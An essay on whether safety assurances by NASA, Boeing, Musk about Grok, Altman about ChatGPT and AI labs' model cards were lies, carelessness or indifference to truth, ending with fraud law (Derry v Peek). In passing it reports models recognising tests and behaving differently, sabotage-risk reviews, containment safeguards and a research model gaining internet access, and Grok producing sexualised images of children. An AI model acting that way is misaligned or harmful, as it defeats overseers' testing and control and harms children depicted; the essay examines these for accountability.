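NASA officials often treated earlier successes as evidence of safety, but the successes were poor evidence for the managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight, because they were nearly as likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, and the 24 before it had all returned. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% (0.99²⁴) if the risk was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000.

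Better evidence was available. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed. Feynman accepted that mature designs failed less often, and that great care might bring a solid rocket's failure rate below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials argued that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they worked out the risk from how safe the shuttle needed to be, they would have reached the same answer however many rockets had failed.

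The estimates for the shuttle's main engines show what managers could have learned by asking. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' history, which included about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Only three of those came in the second half, so he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk was 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems engineers already knew about.

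The experts disagreed about the engine risk. An independent consultant estimated it at 1 or 2 in 100, while engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000. A manager who wanted a reassuring estimate could have cited Rocketdyne's, but even that was ten times the managers' own figure.

NASA also kept certifying parts as fit to fly while it weakened its certification standards. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, once to a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

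Something similar happened with the turbine blades in the engines' fuel pumps. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a certain time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing. NASA eventually let blades run for 1,375 seconds, although it had found cracks in some blades after exactly that long. Someone could then defend the system by counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely, since none had.

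Feynman found a very different attitude among the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as serious. Whatever was wrong with the managers' estimates, not everyone at the agency was indifferent to the truth.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of NASA's perfection and keep its funding, or may have sincerely believed it, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. If they sincerely believed the figure, they were careless. If they gave it to keep the funding, they could have been either lying or indifferent, depending on whether they thought it was false or never considered whether it was true.

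Carelessness seems to me to fit the record best. Officials gave each other detailed arguments about seals and blades in internal reviews, and Feynman thought that they had "fooled themselves". People who didn't care whether the shuttle was safe would have had less need for such arguments, though the launch schedule gave officials another reason to make them. Vaughan's rejection of the theory that amoral managers broke the rules also supports this reading. Calling the figure an honest error would be too generous, since the engineers at Marshall could have corrected it. Whatever the individual managers believed, their way of estimating risk let very little bad news affect the answer, which makes NASA's process indifferent in the same sense as the one at Noor's company.

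### Boeing's assurance about the 737 MAX

Boeing's leaders knew about a specific problem before they gave their best-known assurance. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, faulty data repeatedly set off MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down.

In September 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors, issued orders against Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. According to the SEC's account, as reported in Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022), Boeing's internal safety board decided in November 2018, weeks after the first crash, that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue" that the company had to fix. Senior managers learned of this on about 15 November, according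 to ISS Governance's *December 31st Deadline Approaching in $201 million Boeing SEC Fair Fund* (2024).

Boeing's communications team was preparing a press release at the time, and some early drafts mentioned that the company was working on a software update. The final version, published on 27 November, mentioned neither the update nor MCAS. It highlighted facts that suggested pilot error and poor maintenance, and assured customers and passengers that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC (2022), Muilenburg edited and approved the release.

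The SEC found that Boeing and Muilenburg had negligently violated the antifraud provisions of securities law through this press release and through statements Muilenburg made after the second crash. Without admitting or denying the findings, Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg paid $1 million, both in full. In its *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2024), the SEC describes their fault as a failure to exercise reasonable care. Since the charges required only negligence, the SEC did not have to show that anyone believed the assurance was false. Its chair, Gary Gensler, said that Boeing and Muilenburg had given assurances "despite knowing about serious safety concerns", but a person can know about a concern and still think the plane is safe.

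If the SEC's account is right, Boeing's leaders, unlike Dev, had heard their safety experts' conclusions. They could still have been sincere. Boeing's engineers thought airlines could keep flying the 737 MAX while the company redesigned MCAS, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed, though it wanted the redesign done much sooner. Boeing and the FAA had also told pilots which procedure to follow if the nose dropped. An executive could have concluded that the plane was safe enough to fly in the meantime. But Boeing claimed more than that, and the more modest claim would have been easy to state.

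The changes to the drafts suggest that somebody was choosing which facts to leave out. Whoever cut the mention of the planned update had to know about the update, just as Cassam's advertiser has to know about the poor safety record he hides. Cooley PubCo and ISS Governance disagree about who first suggested the cut, so it is hard to infer any one person's motives from it. The cut may also have had an innocent reason, such as doubt about when the update would be ready, though that would hardly explain leaving out MCAS altogether.

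The sentence about being as safe as any airplane may have come about differently from the cut. Boeing's share price had fallen by more than 11% by 20 November, and Muilenburg had complained in an email that the company was spending too much time "playing defense". A company in that position might have used such a sentence whatever its safety board had found. But an executive who sincerely believed in the plane would also have wanted to defend it, so the email is weak evidence of whether anyone cared if the sentence was true.

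After Boeing issued the press release, a senior official at the National Transportation Safety Board complained that it was "not appropriate" and that it left out some facts and highlighted others to lead readers to Boeing's own conclusions. Boeing did not correct the release, even when selling bonds to investors in 2019. This counts against an honest error, though less than it might, because Boeing had shown drafts to the safety board and the FAA beforehand and may have taken their lack of objection as approval.

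In April 2019, Muilenburg told analysts that there had been "no surprise or gap" in how the 737 MAX was certified. He had some support for this, because an internal review had concluded that the process followed the rules. But the same review had found gaps in the paperwork, and Boeing's lawyers had told him about a chat in which an employee wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)" about MCAS. According to the SEC, Muilenburg found the chat concerning. On these facts, he resembles Ivan, who had some grounds for his assurance but sounded much surer than those grounds justified.

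The Boeing record therefore supports deliberate selection of facts better than it supports indifference or honest error. It doesn't establish that the November assurance was a lie, because that depends on whether the people responsible believed the plane was less safe than they said. The SEC's findings don't show whether they did, and because Boeing and Muilenburg settled, no court tested those findings at trial.

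## Do the safety assurances of AI leaders fit the description?

The SEC could reconstruct how Boeing wrote its press release because it had the drafts and the emails. Outsiders know much less about what the leaders of AI companies had read or asked before giving their assurances. But outsiders can compare a leader's exact words with the evidence available that day, and with what the company said and did later.

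### Elon Musk on Grok's images

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Users of his social network, X, can ask Grok's public account there to alter photographs. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. Many users had asked it to undress women and children in real photographs.

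On 14 January 2026, Musk replied to another user's post about the controversy. Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* quotes him as saying, "I'm not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." He added that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and "will refuse to produce anything illegal". He conceded that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes do something unexpected, in which case "we fix the bug immediately".

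Musk was therefore making at least two claims: that he knew of no such images, and that Grok refuses illegal requests unless somebody tricks it.

By then the press had been covering the subject for nearly two weeks. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's “apology”* (2026) described an apology from Grok for an image of two girls, estimated to be 12 to 16 years old, in sexualised clothing. Grok had written the apology because a user asked for one, so it is poor evidence of what happened and no evidence of what the company thought. On 6 January, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported objections from governments around the world.

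The evidence that bears most directly on Musk's statement came from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and classifies child sexual abuse material. According to NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026), its researchers had seen topless pictures of girls on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok. The girls appeared to be between 11 and 13. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) adds that the foundation considered these images clearly illegal, unlike anything it had found from the Grok chatbot on X. So six days before Musk wrote "literally zero", the press had specifically reported the kind of image he said he knew nothing about, though he could have doubted the forum users' word about which tool they had used.

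People inside his companies had also raised concerns. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, cite two people who said safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Another worker, who labelled pictures for Grok's image generator, estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. Tangermann, in *Grok's Populi*, describes a 2025 report in which twelve current and former xAI workers said they regularly came across sexually explicit material, some of it AI-made and involving child abuse.

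None of this shows that anyone told Musk. Siddiqui and colleagues write that the warnings reached "management", and that Musk was constantly at xAI's offices at the time, sometimes sleeping there. That makes it more likely that he heard about the warnings, but he could still have missed them. Safety staff at X even had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact.

### Where the figure of 23,000 comes from

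Critics often contrast Musk's "zero" with an estimate that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI model sorted the sample. According to Red Hot Cyber, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and people then checked every image of a child by hand.

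The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The Center counted 12,995 images as sexualised and 101 of them as "likely children". It then scaled the 101 up to the total:

(101 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

The estimate rests on a count of 101 in a random sample, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Misjudged ages would add further error, but even the low end of that range is far from zero.

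However, the two numbers count different things.

| | Musk's post | The Center's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of image | Naked images of minors | Sexualised images of likely minors, including photorealistic ones in swimwear or underwear |
| What the number describes | Images Musk was aware of | Images Grok had made, whether or not anyone at xAI had noticed |
| Where | Anything Grok generated | Images on X only |
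| Date | 14 January | 22 January, when the Center published it |

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives two of the Center's examples: a schoolgirl's selfie that Grok altered to show her in a bikini, and a picture of six young girls in micro bikinis. Neither is a naked image, though few people would think them acceptable. The Center ignored the users' prompts, so its estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real children from entirely generated images. Its figure and Musk's could therefore both be correct, and Musk could not have known the Center's figure when he wrote.

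### What Musk's post leaves open

Musk's first claim was a lie only if he believed that at least one naked underage image existed. No public evidence establishes that he did.

Musk may have chosen a statement that was true because it was so narrow. The public was asking whether Grok sexualised children, and he denied only that he was aware of nakedness, which doesn't answer that question. Hana did something similar when she talked about her company's values. But the user Musk was answering may have used those terms first, or Musk may have been thinking of what he believed the law forbids. He may also have written quickly without weighing each word, as many people do on social media.

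He may also have been sincere but mistaken, if he relied on staff who told him that the safeguards were working. Whether that would be an honest error or a careless assertion depends on what he asked them, which no public record shows.

Indifference is harder to assess here than in Dev's case. A speaker who says "I'm not aware of any" usually knows whether that is true, because it concerns his own mind. If he is indifferent, it is to whether the images exist. The less a leader looks into a problem, the easier it is for him to say truthfully that he isn't aware of it. A person who never opens the reports, or who avoids them because he suspects what they contain, can go on saying "literally zero" for years.

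The second claim was an ordinary safety assurance, since parents and regulators might rely on Grok to refuse illegal requests. There was already substantial evidence against it. The exception for hacking also meant that almost no further evidence could disprove it, because Musk could blame each illegal image on a user who had tricked the system. CyberScoop notes that he offered several defences as the criticism grew. This is consistent with both a speaker looking for whatever answer works and one who is learning more each day.

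On the wording alone, the first claim seems best described as narrowly true. The second was worded more confidently than the public evidence allowed. Neither judgement depends on knowing what Musk thought.

### What has happened since

On the day of Musk's post, X announced that Grok's X account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction did not at first cover Grok's separate app. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample, or about 29 pictures, were still available on X the next day. California's Attorney General announced a cease and desist letter to xAI on 16 January (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026), and the European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*,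 2026).

Maruf, in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reports that xAI sued a user in July 2026 for allegedly turning ordinary photographs into sexually explicit images with Grok. The company therefore now maintains that its product has made at least some illegal images, although the lawsuit doesn't show what Musk knew in January.

Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November. Oregon alleges that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and cites X's policy of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that xAI had "lied to our faces about non-existent safety measures". Oregon also cites a rise in the reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to a national clearinghouse, from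 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. These reports cover suspected exploitation in general, so they don't show how many images Grok made, but they do show that part of the organisation was detecting a great deal of suspected abuse in the month Musk wrote his post.

The company replied that protecting children is "non-negotiable" and that the users responsible had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly when people misused the image generator early in the year, and that it now screens every prompt and checks every image. The November reply described protections "designed to refuse" illegal requests, which is more careful than the January assurance that Grok "will refuse" them.

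New Mexico sued on 1 December and, as MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) emphasises, named Musk personally. The state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok was prone to making such material. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement doesn't date those warnings, and the dates matter a great deal. If the case shows that Musk read a message about a naked image of a child before 14 January, his first claim was almost certainly a lie. If it shows that he heard nothing and asked nobody, indifference and carelessness become more plausible.

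### Sam Altman on ChatGPT and mental health

In 2025, OpenAI faced criticism over users who had harmed themselves or lost touch with reality after long conversations with ChatGPT. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, mentions the label "AI psychosis" for some of these cases. OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT more restrictive. On 14 October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would loosen these restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues", had new tools, and would therefore "be able to safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

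Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* gives more of the post, in which Altman conceded that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, but said OpenAI had wanted "to get this right". He offered no figures. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues*, Keegan pointed out that Altman had announced a 120-day plan for new protections just over a month earlier. The plan still had more than two months to run, though OpenAI might have finished the most important work first.

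OpenAI published some of the missing evidence on 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

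These numbers don't show that Altman's assurance was false, though many readers took them as proof. They measure how many users seemed to be in distress, which depends largely on how common distress is in any large population. His claim was about how ChatGPT treats such people, and that treatment could become much safer while many users were still in distress.

Other figures in the same publication are more relevant to his claim. OpenAI tested its models on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty, and counted how often the answers met standards it had developed with mental health clinicians. On suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. On psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI had released the updated model on 3 October, eleven days before Altman's post.

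If these results are right, OpenAI had mitigated the problem in the ordinary sense of making it less severe. That doesn't establish whether it could "safely" relax the restrictions. The tests were harder than typical conversations, so a 9% failure rate doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad answer. But OpenAI wrote the standards and did the scoring itself, and it didn't show that fewer people were coming to harm. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times the day after the figures appeared that the public shouldn't have to take the company's word for it.

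Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is becoming more human again* reports that Altman also said OpenAI would remain cautious about users' mental health, but that it was "not the elected moral police of the world". In November, seven lawsuits in California accused ChatGPT of contributing to suicides and delusions. The deaths in these cases came before the October update, so the lawsuits are weak evidence of whether the update worked. OpenAI had planned to allow erotica for verified adults in December 2025, but postponed it into 2026 to get better at estimating users' ages.

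The public record gives no good reason to think that Altman lied. He was announcing a change his company had made, and the company soon published results that partly supported him. He may well have seen those results before he posted, in which case he resembles Ivan, who had read his test reports and then sounded surer than they justified. He may also have heard only that the update had gone well, and written the sentence because he needed a reason to relax the rules. The later publication can't show which happened, just as a good safety record couldn't in Dev's case.

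### Reports that a model lacks dangerous abilities

AI companies also give assurances in the technical reports, often called system cards or model cards, that accompany new models. These reports usually describe tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or automate AI research. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish this kind of information.

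OpenAI's April 2025 report on its models o3 and o4-mini is typical. In it, OpenAI stated that the models "do not reach the High threshold in any of our three Tracked Categories". In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI added that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do this.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, argues that the reported results don't support this conclusion. On several of the biology tests, o3 did as well as human experts or better. Such results seem to suggest a dangerous ability, or at least don't rule one out, and OpenAI didn't explain why it thought the model fell short or say what result would have changed its mind. Stein-Perlman makes similar complaints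 about Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He also thinks the companies' tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities.

OpenAI could reply that answering questions about a virus is very different from growing one in a laboratory. That year, the research group Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that many of the published tests were too easy to show that an amateur could succeed. This makes OpenAI's conclusion more plausible, but it also means the tests were weak evidence for it. OpenAI does warn in its reports that its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or further training might bring out more.

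The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that only three of the seven companies it examined, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities. One of its expert reviewers complained that even these three seldom explained how a test related to the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

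Stein-Perlman's question about what would have changed OpenAI's mind matters most here. If nothing could have changed it, OpenAI's process showed the same indifference to truth as the one at Noor's company, no matter how many scientists ran the tests.

But there is good evidence that results sometimes change what companies say. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High threshold in biology, as a precaution. In both cases the company declined to say "safe", which most companies have no record of doing. These decisions count against the idea that the reports as a whole show indifference to truth. A sceptic could answer that companies announce a dangerous ability only once they have the protections ready,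 in which case the timing would depend on convenience as well as evidence.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the evidence can get weaker even as the company becomes more open about it. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could do the job of a junior researcher there. The model did so well on most of the automatic tests that the tests could no longer rule this out, and Anthropic said so. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace such a researcher within three months. Sixteen employees are a small group with a stake in the answer, but because Anthropic stated what it had relied on, readers can give the conclusion less weight.

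The remaining explanations are therefore mostly carelessness and overconfidence. Nobody has shown that the people who wrote these reports disbelieved them. Some of the conclusions may have been written with indifference to the truth, but a reader could check this only if the company had stated beforehand which results would count against them.

### Assurances that state their evidence

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases to make this kind of reasoning explicit. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments an AI company could make. It might argue that a model is incapable of causing a disaster. If the model is capable, the company might argue that its controls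 would stop the model, or that the model can be trusted not to try. Each argument needs different evidence, so a critic can see which part to challenge.

OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before release. It also described specific safeguards: its most advanced training runs have no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI had recently paused training for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet, so it had a strong interest in sounding reassuring.

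The claim that OpenAI can stop a job "within 35 seconds" is easier to test than "our system is safe". An employee or inspector could time a halt order, and if the job took two minutes to stop, the claim would be false. They wouldn't need to know anything about the speaker's state of mind. A person who didn't care about the truth would be taking an unnecessary risk by giving a number. But a precise claim can still be a lie, and most people outside OpenAI can't run the test. Stopping a job quickly is also only one part of showing that a model is safe.

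Outside reviewers can help with this. When Anthropic published a report in October 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it let the research organisation METR review the reasoning. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument and published its objections.

A safety case can itself be an indifferent assertion. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had treated the work as filling in forms. They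 apparently believed their conclusion, but it didn't depend on what they found. They resemble Julia in this, though her checks were thorough.

### Warnings for effect

Some critics think AI leaders also exaggerate the dangers, to make their products sound powerful or to encourage laws that hurt competitors. The computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of this in 2023. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected this and pointed out that SB 53, which his company had supported, exempted smaller firms from its main requirements.

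Leaders can be indifferent to the truth of their warnings as well as their assurances. For example, a leader is indifferent if he tries to impress investors by saying that AI might end the human race, and would say so whatever he thought the odds were. But a motive alone doesn't show indifference, since someone who benefits from a warning may have given it because he believes it.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model, is a useful case because it is largely over. In February 2019 the company said that it would not release the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Many researchers called this a publicity stunt. At the time, OpenAI had samples of the model's fluent writing but no record of anyone misusing it. It then released larger and larger versions, while outside partners studied how convincing people found the text and whether extremists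 could adapt the model. It published the full version in November 2019 and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

GPT-2 turned out to be far less dangerous than OpenAI's warning suggested. This doesn't make the warning a lie or an indifferent assertion, since OpenAI had said it was uncertain and was acting as a precaution. It also looked for evidence and changed its position when it found little. The warning did attract attention, but a company that only wanted attention would have had less reason to look for evidence and change its position.

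Other warnings are harder to test. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% or at 50% could both sign it. Like Vale's remark about seeking "zero harm", no evidence would have required changing it. Amodei took more of a risk in May 2025 when he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, because people will be able to check this by 2030.

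Statements that leaders made before they had anything to sell are also informative. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That makes it less likely that he invented the concern later to promote a product, though it doesn't show that he still holds it as strongly. In 2023 he told the United States Senate that the government should license the most powerful models, and in 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. He changed his mind about the remedy, but he could have done so while remaining just as worried about the danger, although critics think his alarm faded when regulation became a real prospect.

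## How does the law treat a speaker who does not care whether a statement is true?

The public record doesn't settle whether any AI leader has given an assurance in Dev's state of mind. Courts often face the same uncertainty, but they still have to decide whether a speaker owes anything to the people who relied on him. The SEC avoided the problem in Boeing's case by alleging only negligence. When a claim depends on fraud, judges have to define a dishonest state of mind, and they were doing so a century before Frankfurt wrote his essay.

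### The tramway prospectus

The leading English case is *Derry v. Peek*, which the House of Lords decided in 1889. An Act of Parliament allowed the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company to move its trams by animal power or, if the Board of Trade consented, by steam. In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus that said the Act gave the company "the right to use steam" in place of horses, and that they expected this to save a good deal of money. They didn't mention the need for the Board's consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused its consent except on certain parts of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued five directors for deceit, the English civil claim for fraud.

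The trial judge believed the directors and dismissed the case, but the Court of Appeal held them liable. Lord Justice Cotton said that a person commits deceit if he makes a false statement "recklessly, or without care whether it is true or false". He took this to mean making the statement without any reasonable ground for believing it, so the directors' sincerity was no defence.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the decision. Lord Herschell, who gave the main opinion, thought Cotton had confused two meanings of "without care". A speaker may not care whether a statement is true, or may believe it without taking enough care to check. Herschell called the first "an essentially different thing" from the second. Dev, who never asked about the tests, is an example of the first, and Farah, who trusted her gut, is an example of the second.

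Herschell concluded that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it:

- knowing that it is false;
- without believing that it is true; or
- recklessly, careless whether it is true or false.

He treated the third form as a case of the second, because he thought that someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true "can have no real belief" in it. So a speaker avoids fraud only if he honestly believes what he says. Motive makes no difference, so Dev would be just as liable if he said his line because he liked how it sounded as he would be if he said it to sell something.

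Herschell infers that a speaker who is indifferent to whether a statement is true does not believe it, which is correct for Dev but not for everyone. Julia ran thorough checks and believed the results, but she would have given the hospital the same assurance whatever the results had been. She is indifferent in Stokke and Fallis's sense, yet she honestly believes what she says, so under Herschell's test she commits no fraud even if a hidden fault makes her statement false.

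### Why speaking without belief deceives

Under Herschell's reasoning, Dev is a fraud even though he has hidden no fact about his system, because he has misled people about his own belief. Anyone who makes a statement for others to act on knows they will assume that he at least believes it. Herschell thought that a speaker who doesn't believe it is as guilty as if he had made any other statement he knew to be false. He relied on an earlier judge, Mr Justice Maule, who had said that a man who asserts something he knows nothing about "takes upon himself to warrant his own belief" in it. Benton similarly argues that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, though Herschell's reasoning requires only that they represent themselves as believing it.

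This reasoning requires that a person can misstate their own state of mind. The England and Wales Court of Appeal had established that in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* in 1885. Directors had asked the public for a loan, saying they would use it to improve the company's buildings, buy horses and vans, and develop its supply of fish, when they really needed the money to pay pressing debts. Their lawyers argued that they had only stated an intention. Lord Justice Bowen replied that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", although he admitted it is very hard to prove.

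The judges in *Edgington* disagreed about the directors' state of mind. Lord Justice Fry thought the directors knew their statement was false, while Bowen would say only that they had made it recklessly enough to count as fraud, but the directors lost on either view. A journalist who can't tell whether an executive resembles Carla or Dev hasn't answered her question, but a court that can't tell can still give judgment against the executive.

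Lord Cairns had said in an earlier case that people who assert things of which they are ignorant are as responsible as if they had known them to be untrue. Herschell read this as covering only people who are conscious of their ignorance, since otherwise anyone who made an innocent mistake would be liable. That reading might exclude Dev, who may never have asked himself whether he knew anything about the tests. But he still lacked the honest belief that Herschell's main test requires. That test should probably decide the matter, because otherwise a speaker could escape liability by thinking even less.

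### Missing grounds as evidence

Herschell accepted that a man who forms his belief carelessly "may be blameworthy". Lord Bramwell, who sat with him, called a man who speaks without regard for truth or falsity "a rogue", but thought that believing something without reasonable grounds showed at most "mental culpability", if there was such a thing.

Poor grounds still matter in a fraud case because they help a court decide whether the speaker really believed the statement. Farah says she believed her system was safe. If she had some experience of similar systems, a court might accept this. If five engineers had told her that morning that the system was about to catch fire, the court might conclude that nobody in her position could have believed it was safe, and that she was lying about her belief as well as about the system. Herschell thought the grounds for a belief could be weak enough on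 their own to convince a court that the belief wasn't real. But if the court decides that she did believe it, her bad reasons don't make her statement fraudulent.

Herschell made one exception, or something close to it. If a speaker had "shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely abstained from inquiring into them", Herschell would hold that the speaker had no honest belief and was as fraudulent as a liar. Philosophers disagree about whether wilful ignorance deserves the same blame as knowledge, but Herschell treated them alike in the law of deceit.

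The directors' evidence shows how much depends on this kind of inference. Wilde, a barrister, thought the Board had in practice already consented, because it had seen the company's plans for steam and raised no objection. Pethick thought the Board couldn't refuse if the company met its reasonable requirements. Moore had relied on the company's solicitors, much as Greg relied on a briefing. Peek's lawyers argued that Derry had never bothered to consider whether the statement was true, which would have put him in the same position as Dev. Herschell found Derry's evidence "somewhat confused", but accepted that he had believed the company had the right to use steam and had not thought about the need for consent when the prospectus came out.

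Herschell was strongly convinced that a reasonable man who knew what the directors knew might have believed what they said they believed. An inspector reporting to the Board of Trade had made the same mistake in his own report. But every director except Wilde had taken money from the company's promoters, which Herschell thought most improper. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Halsbury, agreed with the result, but less happily. He would have liked to hear from whoever drafted the prospectus, and to know why a change in its form had made the claim about steam so prominent.

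Herschell reached his conclusion "with some reluctance". He thought there was much to be said for a legal duty on company directors to take reasonable care, but that Parliament should impose it openly rather than have judges stretch the meaning of fraud. Parliament did so the next year with the Directors Liability Act 1890, which made a director liable for an untrue statement in a prospectus unless he had reasonable grounds to believe it and did believe it. The House of Lords did not accept until 1963, in *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, that a speaker could owe a general duty of care for statements that cause only financial loss.

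### Claiming more confidence or better grounds

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law by the judges, professors and practising lawyers of the American Law Institute. Under Section 526, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes it is untrue, is less confident in it than he states or implies, or knows he lacks the basis for it that he states or implies.

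Carla's assurance is fraudulent in the first way. Dev's is fraudulent in the second, because he sounded sure but had no confidence in what he said. The rule applies whether or not he noticed his lack of confidence, which resolves a question *Derry* left open.

Section 526 also covers some people who might escape liability under Herschell's test. Ivan thought it 60% likely that his system was safe and said flatly that it was. He could argue in an English court that he believed it, but he plainly lacked the confidence he implied. Farah is confident, so only the third way could apply to her. If she realised that the journalist would assume she had seen test results, she knew that she didn't have the basis she implied, and her sincere belief that the system was safe would be no defence. If she thought everyone understood that executives go by instinct, she was merely careless.

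False statements to investors fall under separate rules. The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that negligence isn't enough for a private lawsuit under the main federal rule against securities fraud. The investor has to show that the defendant meant to deceive. The Court left open whether recklessness could be enough, but the federal appeals courts have generally accepted that it can.

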